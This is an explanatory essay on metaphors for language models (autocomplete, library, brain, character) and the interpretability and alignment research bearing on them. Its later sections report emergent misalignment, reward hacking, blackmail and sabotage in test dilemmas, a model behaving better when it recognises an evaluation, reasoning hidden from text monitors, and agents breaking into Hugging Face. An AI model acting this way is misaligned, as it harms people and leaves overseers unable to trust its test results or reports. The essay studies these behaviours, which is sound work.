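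Bender and colleagues' warning about fluent text still applies to mathematics. A false proof can read as well as a true one, and we could expect a text predictor to produce many false proofs. OpenAI also released a version of this proof for Lean, a program that checks each step of an argument, so readers don't have to judge the proof by how convincing it sounds.

### Averages, copies and publishers' rules

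Lin traces many mistakes about language models to four distinctions that people overlook:

| Distinction | A mistake people make by ignoring it |
|---|---|
| How developers trained a model, and what the finished system can do | It predicts words, so it cannot do research |
| All the texts a model might produce, and the one it did produce | This answer is bland, so every answer must be |
| What is in the weights, in the context, and in files outside the model | It remembers everything anyone tells it |
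| Doing a task well, and being an agent with beliefs and wishes | It writes like a person, so it wants things |

Three of the six misconceptions Lin lists concern text prediction. One is that a model is just autocomplete, which ignores the difference between training and the finished system. In one experiment he cites, giving GPT-4 search results improved its factual accuracy by 32.6 to 49 percent. How people work with a model can also matter. In a 2024 trial, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher on diagnosis than doctors with ordinary reference materials, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the second group. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI system assessed each case separately, and the system then combined the two assessments. Doctors working this way scored 82 to 85 percent, compared with 75 percent for those with ordinary materials.

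A language model can produce more than the average of the internet. Suppose a model gives "happy" a probability of 50 percent, "glad" 30 percent and "jubilant" 20 percent. Software that always picks the likeliest word will write "happy" every time, while software that picks in proportion to the probabilities will write "jubilant" one time in five. Lin therefore attributes bland writing mostly to companies' choices, including how the software picks words and which answers post-training rewards. But he also cites a study in which stories written with AI help were more alike than stories written without it, so "average" may be a fair description of what people get from the usual settings.

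The third is that models just memorise their training text. They sometimes reproduce famous passages and standard wording, which raises privacy and copyright concerns, but Lin says most of what they write is not copied. The practical response is to check whether a given passage matches an existing text.

Lin also examined the AI guidance that three publishers of psychology research gave authors as of April 2026. The Association for Psychological Science warned that models can write things that are "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that this treats a model as only a text generator and ignores systems that search for sources and check claims. SAGE warned that some models have no information from after a certain year, but a chatbot that searches the web can find newer work. The American Psychological Association said that the organisation running an AI system will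 probably have access to whatever people enter, but that depends on where the product stores the information and who can read it.

Lin's criticism of the APS warning seems too strong. The policy said only that models *can* produce such text, which is true, and its editors may well have known about search tools. His point about dates has a clearer practical consequence, since an editor who worries only about when training ended may overlook a chatbot that finds last week's paper and misreports it. Better wording alone may not change much. In an analysis Lin cites, about 70 percent of journals had adopted AI policies, but the researchers found no difference in how common AI-assisted writing was between those journals and the rest.

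### Models as a cultural technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, building on work with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, compare language models to a library and other ways of storing what people have learned. In *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, Farrell (2026) argues that to predict text, a model has to capture the structure of written culture, including how one body of knowledge connects to another. He considers the model neither an individual mind in the making nor a parrot.

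A library cannot write a proof, so Farrell adds a second comparison. Traditional singers of long epics in Yugoslavia learned stock situations, names and poetic conventions, which they could use to build a new version at each performance instead of memorising thousands of lines. Farrell thinks a model's summary of written culture works in a similar way. An AI agent can use that summary to combine mathematical ideas, check whether Lean accepts them, and try again. Farrell explains AI hacking in the same way, because an agent can try a series of known weaknesses and learn at each step whether it has got in.

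Like the autocomplete comparison, this account starts from text prediction, but it allows for new results, especially where an agent can make many attempts and get reliable feedback on which ones worked. It gives less reason to expect them where feedback is slow or ambiguous, as when an agent advises on a ten-year housing policy. The account also leads to different expectations than the comparison with a colleague. A colleague carries much the same aims from one job to the next, whereas Farrell sees a model as containing many stock characters and stories, and the text it receives affects which of them it follows.

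The account has not yet successfully predicted anything. Farrell published it in late October 2026, after AI systems had already produced major proofs and broken into real computer networks. It could also fit many outcomes, because nearly any success can count as a new combination of things people have written. Farrell and Shalizi had earlier compared models to markets, bureaucracies and democracies, and Barak objected that this didn't capture how people use models as tutors or coding assistants. The comparisons to a library and a singer fit those uses better.

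A fairer test would use knowledge that nobody has written down. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to schedule its operations, and the staff follow unwritten rules, such as never booking two particular surgeons on the same morning. If a model is a store of written culture, it should apply the general principles of scheduling well but break these rules until someone puts them into its context or the scheduling software reports a conflict. A new employee would also break some of them, but would learn others by watching colleagues.

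## Does comparing a network to a brain help people understand its internals?

Comparing a language model to a brain describes the machinery inside it, while comparisons with autocomplete or a library describe what it does with text. The brain comparison gave neural networks their name. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified mathematical nerve cell, and engineers still call networks of such units neural.

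AI companies use the comparison too. Anthropic writes in its information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* that nobody understands how large language models work, and suggests, "Think of it like the human brain". The brain was also one of the two most common comparisons in Cheng and colleagues' survey of Americans.

### Which parts correspond

An artificial neuron, also called a unit, is a small calculation. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total:

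output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. In many networks, f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A nerve cell also combines signals it receives through connections of different strengths, and it fires when the combined signal is strong enough.

| In a brain | In a language model | Where the comparison fails |
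|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Unit | A nerve cell sends brief electrical pulses called spikes, and their timing can matter. A unit outputs one number for each token |
| Synapse, the junction between two neurons | Weight | Synapses work mostly by chemistry, and hormones and other substances can change how whole regions respond. A weight is a single number |
| Learning | Training | People go on learning all their lives. A model's weights normally stay fixed after release |
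| The activity behind a thought | Activations, the numbers the units output for a particular text | A brain is always active and belongs to one body. Many copies of a model can run at once, each computing only when it has text to process |

The comparison is right that a network, like a brain, stores what it has learned in the strengths of an enormous number of connections, and that no programmer put it there. An overseer who thinks of a brain will not ask to see the line of code that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, as someone who thinks of ordinary software might.

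But the shared word "neuron" is misleading, because a biological neuron is much more complex than an artificial one. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex.

Networks and brains differ in how they learn and in their bodies, so comparing them can mislead someone investigating an incident. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, the investigator may want to ask it what happened, as they would ask an employee. But a fresh copy of the agent will have no record of the incident unless someone supplies the logs, and it will not have learned from the incident to be more careful.

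The brain comparison also makes a model sound harder to examine than it is. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that researchers know exactly what arithmetic each unit does, but not why the arithmetic produces the model's behaviour. Neuroscientists have a similar problem, and they can record only a tiny fraction of a brain's cells. Researchers with access to a model's weights, however, can record every unit, run the same text again, and change one number to see what happens.

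### Does one neuron stand for one thing?

Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from single nerve cells in patients with epilepsy (*Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, 2005). One cell responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other people, animals or buildings. If artificial networks are organised in the same way, they should contain units that stand for single things. An overseer could then look for the unit that stands for deception and watch when it becomes active.

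For years, the evidence from artificial networks was mostly against interpreting them one neuron at a time. According to the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a 2013 study of image networks found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. A well-known neuron in another image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they seem to have several unrelated functions. In 2023 Anthropic concluded that the individual neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding".

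The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons will store several concepts across the same neurons. Suppose a network has only two units and must keep track of three topics. It could give each topic its own pattern of activity:

| Topic | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tax law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

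To check for a topic, a later part of the network multiplies each unit's activity by the matching number in that topic's row and adds the two results. If the text is about cats, the activities are 1 and 0, so the score is 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the other topics. Ignoring negative scores leaves only cats, the right answer.

If the text is about cats and cars, the patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87. Cats and cars score 0.5 each and tax law scores −1, so the network can still detect both topics, but more weakly. If all three topics come up together, the patterns cancel out and every score is zero. So the scheme works as long as the topics rarely appear together. With thousands of units, a network can hold far more patterns than it has units, with only a little overlap.

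Someone who looked only at unit 1 would see it react to cats, cars and tax law, and could make no sense of it. If real networks work this way, researchers have to separate the patterns before they can study them. Many therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to break the first one's activity down into more recognisable features. Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool, the substitute model, to find the planned rhyme.

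### Neurons look clearer in 2026

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and other researchers had misread the early evidence. He had helped find the examples that made superposition famous. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), citing a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now says the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have.

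Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers had found many of the puzzling neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. With now-standard architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were. Under superposition, a smaller network should represent more unrelated things in each neuron. When Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones instead had broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds.

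Cammarata gave a preliminary estimate for language models, based on the open model Qwen3-32B. He counted each neuron's positive and negative directions, or poles, separately because they can do different things. About 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. An OpenAI project he started in 2023 had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

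Those two percentages come from different models and different tools, and the newer one depends heavily on what counts as one job for a neuron. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats these as offshoots of a single job, though a stricter judge might count several. He thinks neurons often grow this way during training, like one that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He also warns against relying too much on the newer percentage.

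In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron active and what it adds to the model's output. They read these contributions with the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). They then tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

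One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushed the model's output toward "John", so its effect was consistent even though the inputs that activated it seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result is narrower than Cammarata's because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

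Other work supports treating neurons as useful units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's activity takes about as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. A second model used the descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text, and was right 95 percent of the time. This test is fairly easy because the comparison text is random. The descriptions were also good enough for a harder test, which was to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

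### A label for every neuron is not an explanation

Tigges and colleagues also found that a model predicted almost as well without most of its neurons' activity at any given moment. In the model they used, each token passes through only a few groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in those experts to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

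In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group writing as inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models. They allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in error and counted how many neurons each model needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

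Both findings can be true, because each neuron may have a job that can be described in one sentence while the model uses hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose one token. An official who browses a catalogue of labelled neurons may feel that they understand the model, but the labels leave out how the neurons work together. This is another example of the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in response to Cammarata that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch.

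The brain comparison's prediction now looks closer to right than it did in 2023, at least for the main job of most neurons. But researchers changed their minds about artificial neurons because of experiments on artificial networks. Brain research could have suggested the opposite prediction just as easily. Neuroscientists have found many cells in the front of the brain that respond to mixtures of things, and the Jennifer Aniston cell later responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

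### Testing neuroscience on a chip

People who compare networks to brains may also expect the methods of neuroscience to explain how networks work. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested such methods on a system that engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6502 chip from the 1970s. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They treated its transistors like neurons and the games like an animal's behaviour.

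Neuroscientists learn about brain regions by studying what people and animals can no longer do after damage. Jonas and Kording did the same with the chip by disabling its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game. Each of these transistors does a tiny, general operation that only one game happened to depend on, so it would be wrong to call any of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

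They also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as neuroscientists look for cells tuned to features of an image. They found some, although those transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness. Another method, which detects patterns shared across many transistors, did pick out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed how transistors form logic gates, how gates form parts such as adders and registers, and how those parts carry out a program's instructions.

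A neural network is more like a brain than a chip is, so the methods might work better on networks. Still, some of the same problems arise. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) describes how a standard way of inferring connections between nerve cells fails because brain circuits keep working when disturbed. Language models can be robust in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so a neuron may be involved even if switching it off has no effect.

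### Do language models match brain recordings?

Schrimpf and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Architecture of Language*, compared 43 language models directly with human brains. They used brain recordings of people reading or listening to language, and gave the models the same words. For each model, they fitted a formula that predicted the recordings from the model's activations, then tested it on recordings they had held back. Brain recordings are noisy, so they scored each model against the best result the noise would allow. On some of the recordings, the best models came close to 100 percent of that limit. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain recordings better.

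The match between language models and brain recordings does not establish that the models process language as people do. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and found simpler explanations for much of the match. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. If researchers choose the held-back sentences at random, most of them come from passages partly used to fit the formula. With sentences chosen this way, a measure based only on closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did.

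When Feghhi and colleagues held back whole passages instead, the advantage from closeness in time disappeared. Untrained models then predicted nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage could explain. For GPT-2 XL, a trained model, those two features and the standard meanings of individual words accounted for most of the match. More complex features, such as sentence structure, accounted for only a small part.

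A high brain score is weak evidence that a model works like a brain, and no evidence about whether it has human motives. An overseer who hears that a model "matches the human brain" should ask how well sentence length alone would have predicted the same brain data.

### What researchers can read from a model now

Researchers can use a model's internals without explaining all of them, and a full explanation of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to explain neural networks fully, was moving to safety work that could prove useful within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) had described a similar change a year earlier.

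Overseers may soon learn less from what models write. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only text could miss a plan the model never writes down.

Tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language have made more progress. Anthropic now monitors deployed models with systems based on these tools, though Lindsey's team does not consider those systems reliable enough to be the main defence. The team also examines models' internals when investigating incidents, because what a model was representing when it acted often matters.

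*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case relevant to overseers who must decide whether good test results will hold up in use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. Lindsey's team found a pattern of activity associated with recognising an evaluation and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 percent. The subtraction removed only part of the model's recognition, so the rate without any recognition could be higher. A manager has no comparable way to make an employee on probation less aware of being watched.

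Single neurons can also help detect harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually did this better than a keyword search, but less well than programs trained on labelled examples. They also examined methods for making models forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A regulator who saw only that such a model failed a test of hazardous knowledge could wrongly conclude that the danger was gone.

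### When people compare themselves to language models

People can also make the comparison in reverse, using language models to explain the human mind. In *LLMorphism* (2026), the psychologist Valerio Capraro uses the title term for the biased belief that human thinking works like a large language model. Someone might say that a colleague is "just pattern-matching" or that a witness "hallucinated" a detail, and gradually come to mean it literally.

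Capraro proposes two ways the belief could spread. One is analogy of the kind Gentner described, in which people notice that models and humans produce similar language and infer that similar processes produce it. The other is vocabulary, since words such as "prompting" and "training data" are now familiar enough to describe people with, as earlier generations did with terms from hydraulics and computing.

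Different processes can give the same output, so similar language does not prove similar thinking. A schoolchild and Claude 3.5 Haiku both get 95 for 36 + 59, but by different methods. Capraro accepts that people predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. Treating those similarities as a full account of the mind is a mistake because it leaves out the body, emotions, childhood development, thought without words, and having to answer to other people for what one says.

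If officials made this mistake, they might replace a human reviewer with a model because both write convincing reports, and lose the reviewer's practical knowledge and accountability. Capraro worries that doctors could give too much weight to what patients say and too little to how they look. Doctors might then underestimate how ill an articulate patient is, or misread one who struggles with the language.

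He presents these dangers as hypotheses, since nobody has yet measured how common the belief is or what effects it has. He also expects nurses, therapists and teachers of young children to be less likely to hold the belief, because they regularly see sides of people that text does not capture. Researchers could test this by asking nurses and copywriters the same questions about how people think.

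## Does it help to think of a model as playing a character?

Most pretraining text has an author, and much of it has characters too. To predict the next line of a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a model needs to track what each of them knows and wants. It needs to imitate several people to continue an argument on a web forum. A model that predicts text well therefore learns to produce many characters, somewhat as a novelist does.

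Post-training makes one character the default. Developers write a conversation as a script with two parts, a user and an assistant, and train the model to write the assistant's lines well. On this view, someone who chats with Claude is talking to a character, and the model is more like the author.

An early version of the idea is *Simulators*, an essay published under the name Janus in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, earlier researchers had expected AI to be an agent with its own goal, a genie that follows orders, or an oracle that answers questions. Janus argued that a language model can simulate any of these but is none of them. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described what chatbots do as role play. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic (2026), developed the idea into a general account of AI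 assistants, using "persona" to mean a character, and collected the evidence for it.

Under this account, an overseer can take Dennett's intentional stance towards the assistant without taking it towards the network. Readers can similarly say that Hamlet fears acting rashly without attributing fears to the printed text. Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to ask what the assistant believes and values, even if it is risky to ask this about the network that generates its words.

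### What one trait should bring with it

In human writing, certain traits tend to go together. A character who secretly leaves a security hole in a customer's program is more likely than most to lie or to wish people harm. If training adjusts a character, then training a model in one trait should also strengthen the traits that usually accompany it in human writing, even if they appear nowhere in the training examples. Someone who thinks of a model as ordinary software would expect training it on insecure code to affect only the code it writes.

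Marks and colleagues suggest asking, about each training example, what sort of character would give this answer to this request. The reasoning follows Bayes' rule, which also explained the cipher mistakes:

P(character | example) is proportional to P(example | character) × P(character)

Suppose the assistant is at first 99 percent likely to be well-meaning and 1 percent likely to be malicious. A well-meaning programmer leaves a security hole in 1 program out of 100, and a malicious one in 1 out of 2. After one insecure program, the probability that the assistant is malicious rises to 34 percent, and after a second it reaches 96 percent.

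Now suppose the user had asked for an insecure program, perhaps for a class on computer security. Both characters would probably write one, so the example doesn't help tell them apart, and the probability of malice stays at 1 percent. The account therefore also predicts that bad behaviour will spread less if the training examples present it as something the user wanted.

Real training adjusts weights a little at a time and does not calculate these probabilities. Marks and colleagues think the claim that training only chooses among existing characters is too strong. But the two predictions are specific enough to test.

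### Insecure code and unsafe advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished language models, or trained them further, on a small set of examples in which an assistant answered simple programming requests with insecure code. Afterwards the models' output also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

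Other traits spread in the same way. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct around 1880. The two traits go together because a writer who uses the old names is more likely to have lived in the nineteenth century.

Emergent misalignment surprised people before the character account was used to explain it, so the explanation is only limited evidence for the account. Evidence from inside a model supports the account more directly. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after this kind of fine-tuning and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening the feature made the model misbehave more, and suppressing it made the model misbehave less.

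Fine-tuning on insecure code may also make a model worse at playing characters in general. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which models took on different personas and answered a questionnaire about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose either end of the scale 19 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 73 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code. If fine-tuning had only replaced a kind assistant with a cruel one, the model should still have been able to play a person with moderate views. However, fine-tuning on secure code raised the figure to 48 percent, so more than half of the increase came from something other than the insecurity of the code.

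### How far a bad habit spreads

The account predicts which traits will spread together, but not how far. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured this by fine-tuning five models on unsafe answers to questions about medicine or extreme sports. They then counted unsafe answers on other subjects, such as cooking and do-it-yourself repairs. They found that the two rates were related by a simple formula:

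z(other subject) = α + β × z(trained subject)

Here z is a percentage converted to a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 16 percent becomes −1. The slope β measures how strongly the habit spreads. With made-up values of α = −1 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50 percent of medical questions would give them to 16 percent of repair questions. If the medical rate rose to 84 percent, the repair rate would rise to 31 percent.

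For each pair of subjects, all five models fell close to the same line. The line was less accurate for a model that Mukherjee and colleagues had left out when fitting it. In those tests, it typically explained about two thirds of the variation in unsafe answers and 94 percent of the variation in a second trait, excessive flattery. Changing common training settings, such as the learning rate, mostly moved a model along its line, so settings that reduced spreading also reduced how much the model learned the original habit.

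A company that finds its fine-tuned model giving unsafe medical advice should therefore check the model's advice on other subjects too. The spread of unsafe advice from one subject to another is milder than the spread Betley and colleagues found, because unsafe advice about medicine is much like unsafe advice about ladders.

The character account does not easily explain one of the results. A network processes text in a series of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues also tried adjusting only three layers at a time. The slope from medicine to repairs was 0.63 when they adjusted the first three layers and 0.37 when they adjusted the last three. The unsafe habit spread less in the second case even though the training examples, and so the evidence about the assistant's character, were the same. Perhaps the early layers do more to determine which character the model plays, but the account did not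 predict this. Flattery, though, spread about equally whichever layers they adjusted.

### Cheating with permission

The second prediction concerns permission. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to reward hack, or get a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The models went on to other kinds of misconduct, but less so when the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable. Similarly, models trained on the same code as in the insecure code experiment did not become broadly misaligned when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code.

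Marks and colleagues compare training a model to raising a child. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, while one praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act.

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to keep its instructions secret. It could train the chatbot to say that it has none or that it can't share them. Both answers protect the secret, but the first is a lie. If the chatbot is playing a character, Marks and colleagues expect that training it to tell this lie would make it more willing to lie about other things.

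But presenting a behaviour as part of a role does not always contain it. OpenAI rewarded a chatbot for using metaphors about creatures when it was instructed to be nerdy, and the chatbot began to mention goblins under other instructions too. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated why some habits spread like this and others do not. They trained two small models in four behaviours, including reward hacking and mentioning goblins, under 15 sets of instructions. They then tested the 120 resulting fine-tuned models under the other instructions as well.

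A behaviour spread more widely when the character the model played during training was close to its default character. For example, a behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. Zhao and colleagues measured closeness by comparing the model's internal activity under the instructions for each character. Behaviours tended to stay more confined to the training character when it was further from the default, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

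To check that closeness was a cause, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to answer as it would by default even when instructed to be playful. They then trained it to reward hack under the playful instructions. Without the first step, the model reward hacked 18.5 percentage points more often under those instructions than under others, but the first step eliminated this gap. The same step had less effect on goblins, narrowing the gap from 61.9 points to 51.3.

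Permitting the behavior shown in an example changes what the example implies about the assistant. The distance between the character in the example and the default character determines whether the lesson affects the default character at all. A developer who relies on only one of these factors could be surprised by the effect of the other.

### Teaching a character its reasons

If bad examples can spoil a character, good ones should be able to improve it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on older Claude models. They put the models in fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging a rival's research or framing someone for a crime. Before further training, Claude Sonnet 4 took the bait in 22 percent of cases on average. They then tried several kinds of training:

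| Further training | Tokens | Misconduct in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because the model only gave advice in a chat during that training, while in the tests it was an agent that could act. Someone who thinks of a model as matching new text to similar old text would have expected the examples most like the tests to help most. If training shapes a character, training it to give thoughtful advice can improve how it behaves in other settings.

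The quality of the advice mattered. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, almost as high as with no further training.

Training on stories also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fiction about AI systems behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. They think the original misconduct came partly from science fiction, because the model treated a dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests its good behaviour depended partly on which character it was playing.

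In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate close to zero after training on dilemmas like those in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The near-zero rate could mislead an overseer. A person who turned down every bribe in a realistic test would probably be honest elsewhere, but a model may have learned only what to do in that kind of test. Even in December 2026, Lindsey's team at Anthropic reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

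So developers may or may not succeed in creating a character. Kutasov and colleagues asked models either "what do you think" or "what does Claude think", and the answers differed even for Claude Opus 4.5, which is one sign of incomplete success. They also do not know exactly why the stories worked, and any stories about kind AI systems might have worked equally well.

### How human is the assistant?

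The assistant sometimes talks as if it were human. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained a craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer. Nobody would train a model to say these things, but they make sense if the model builds its assistant partly out of human characters.

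The assistant doesn't necessarily make the choices a typical person would. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability different models gave to the answer each participant chose. Models predicted people's answers better after pretraining alone than after post-training.

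The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. But in the Qwen family of models, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the pretrained versions got better at predicting people. The difference was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers removes human shortcuts and biases from the model.

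This is consistent with the character account, because an unusually careful and well-informed character would also be bad at predicting ordinary people. But it limits what an overseer can infer. For example, an official who wants to know where citizens will misread a tax form should not assume the form is clear because a chatbot understood it.

Asking the model to play a citizen may not help much. Binz and colleagues gave models information about each participant, such as age, nationality and education, and this made almost no difference to how well they predicted that person's answers. A model can sound like a 35-year-old nurse and still not make the choices a particular nurse of that age would make.

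### Edmund in *King Lear*

Anthropic researchers used Edmund, the villain of Shakespeare's *King Lear*, to explain why a model that learns to cheat might go on to do worse things. Edmund complains that people brand him as base and decides to live up to the name. Weatherby (2026) objected to the comparison in a *New York Times* essay, *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*. He accepts harmless figures of speech, such as saying that a dog loves its owner, but he thinks that describing computer programs as if they had souls feeds panic about AI and makes sensible regulation harder.

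The comparison with Edmund leads to a prediction that could have failed, which counts in its favour. If cheating spreads because of what it implies about the cheat, the same cheating should spread less when it is allowed, and it did. Describing the model as a computer program is accurate, but it gives no reason to expect a sentence permitting the cheating to matter. The prediction follows from the arithmetic about two kinds of programmer, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about souls.

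Weatherby is more convincing about the story that comes with the comparison. Edmund hears what people call him, resents it and makes a decision. In training, a program adjusts the weights, and the experiments on permission give no evidence of resentment or a decision. An official who took the comparison literally might try to talk a released model out of its bad character, but a conversation doesn't change the weights.

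In the blog post *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) makes a broader case for comparing AI agents to humans. He discusses the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Some of the agents divided into planners and workers, some sacrificed themselves for the group, and others argued or refused to help. Goedecke argues that thinking of the agents as human-like explains all of this, while someone who thinks of them as parrots needs a new theory for each behaviour.

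Goedecke says that people who compared AI to humans had arguably predicted cooperative, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009. But people both cooperate and refuse to, so the comparison would have fitted either outcome. The experiments on permission are better evidence because researchers changed one thing and compared the results.

### Copies, memory and rewards

A character like Hamlet is in one place at a time and remembers the ghost in the next scene, but many copies of a model can run at once, and they normally share no memory. If the assistant promises one user not to delete any files, that promise doesn't carry over to the next conversation.

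The number of copies of a model also changes what counts as good character. A person who would do something terrible in one situation out of 10,000 may never face that situation, and their friends would rightly call them trustworthy. A model with the same tendency would do it about 100 times in a million situations.

The character account relies on what usually goes together in human writing, so it is of little use where there is hardly any relevant writing. Few stories, for example, have a hero who, like an AI assistant, exists in many simultaneous copies and has no lasting memory. Marks and colleagues propose adding stories about such characters to the training text. A model might imitate those characters, but the assistant would still have no lasting memory.

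Mistakes that people rarely make are another problem for the idea that a model plays a character. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 at first denied that 3 + 5 = 8, then said the equation was correct and apologised. Marks and colleagues reply that an author can write a character badly, and that the model was probably trying to combine two incompatible ideas of the assistant. They may be right, but if any strange behaviour can count as bad writing, the account becomes hard to refute. An overseer should use the account to predict what an assistant will attempt, and test its abilities separately.

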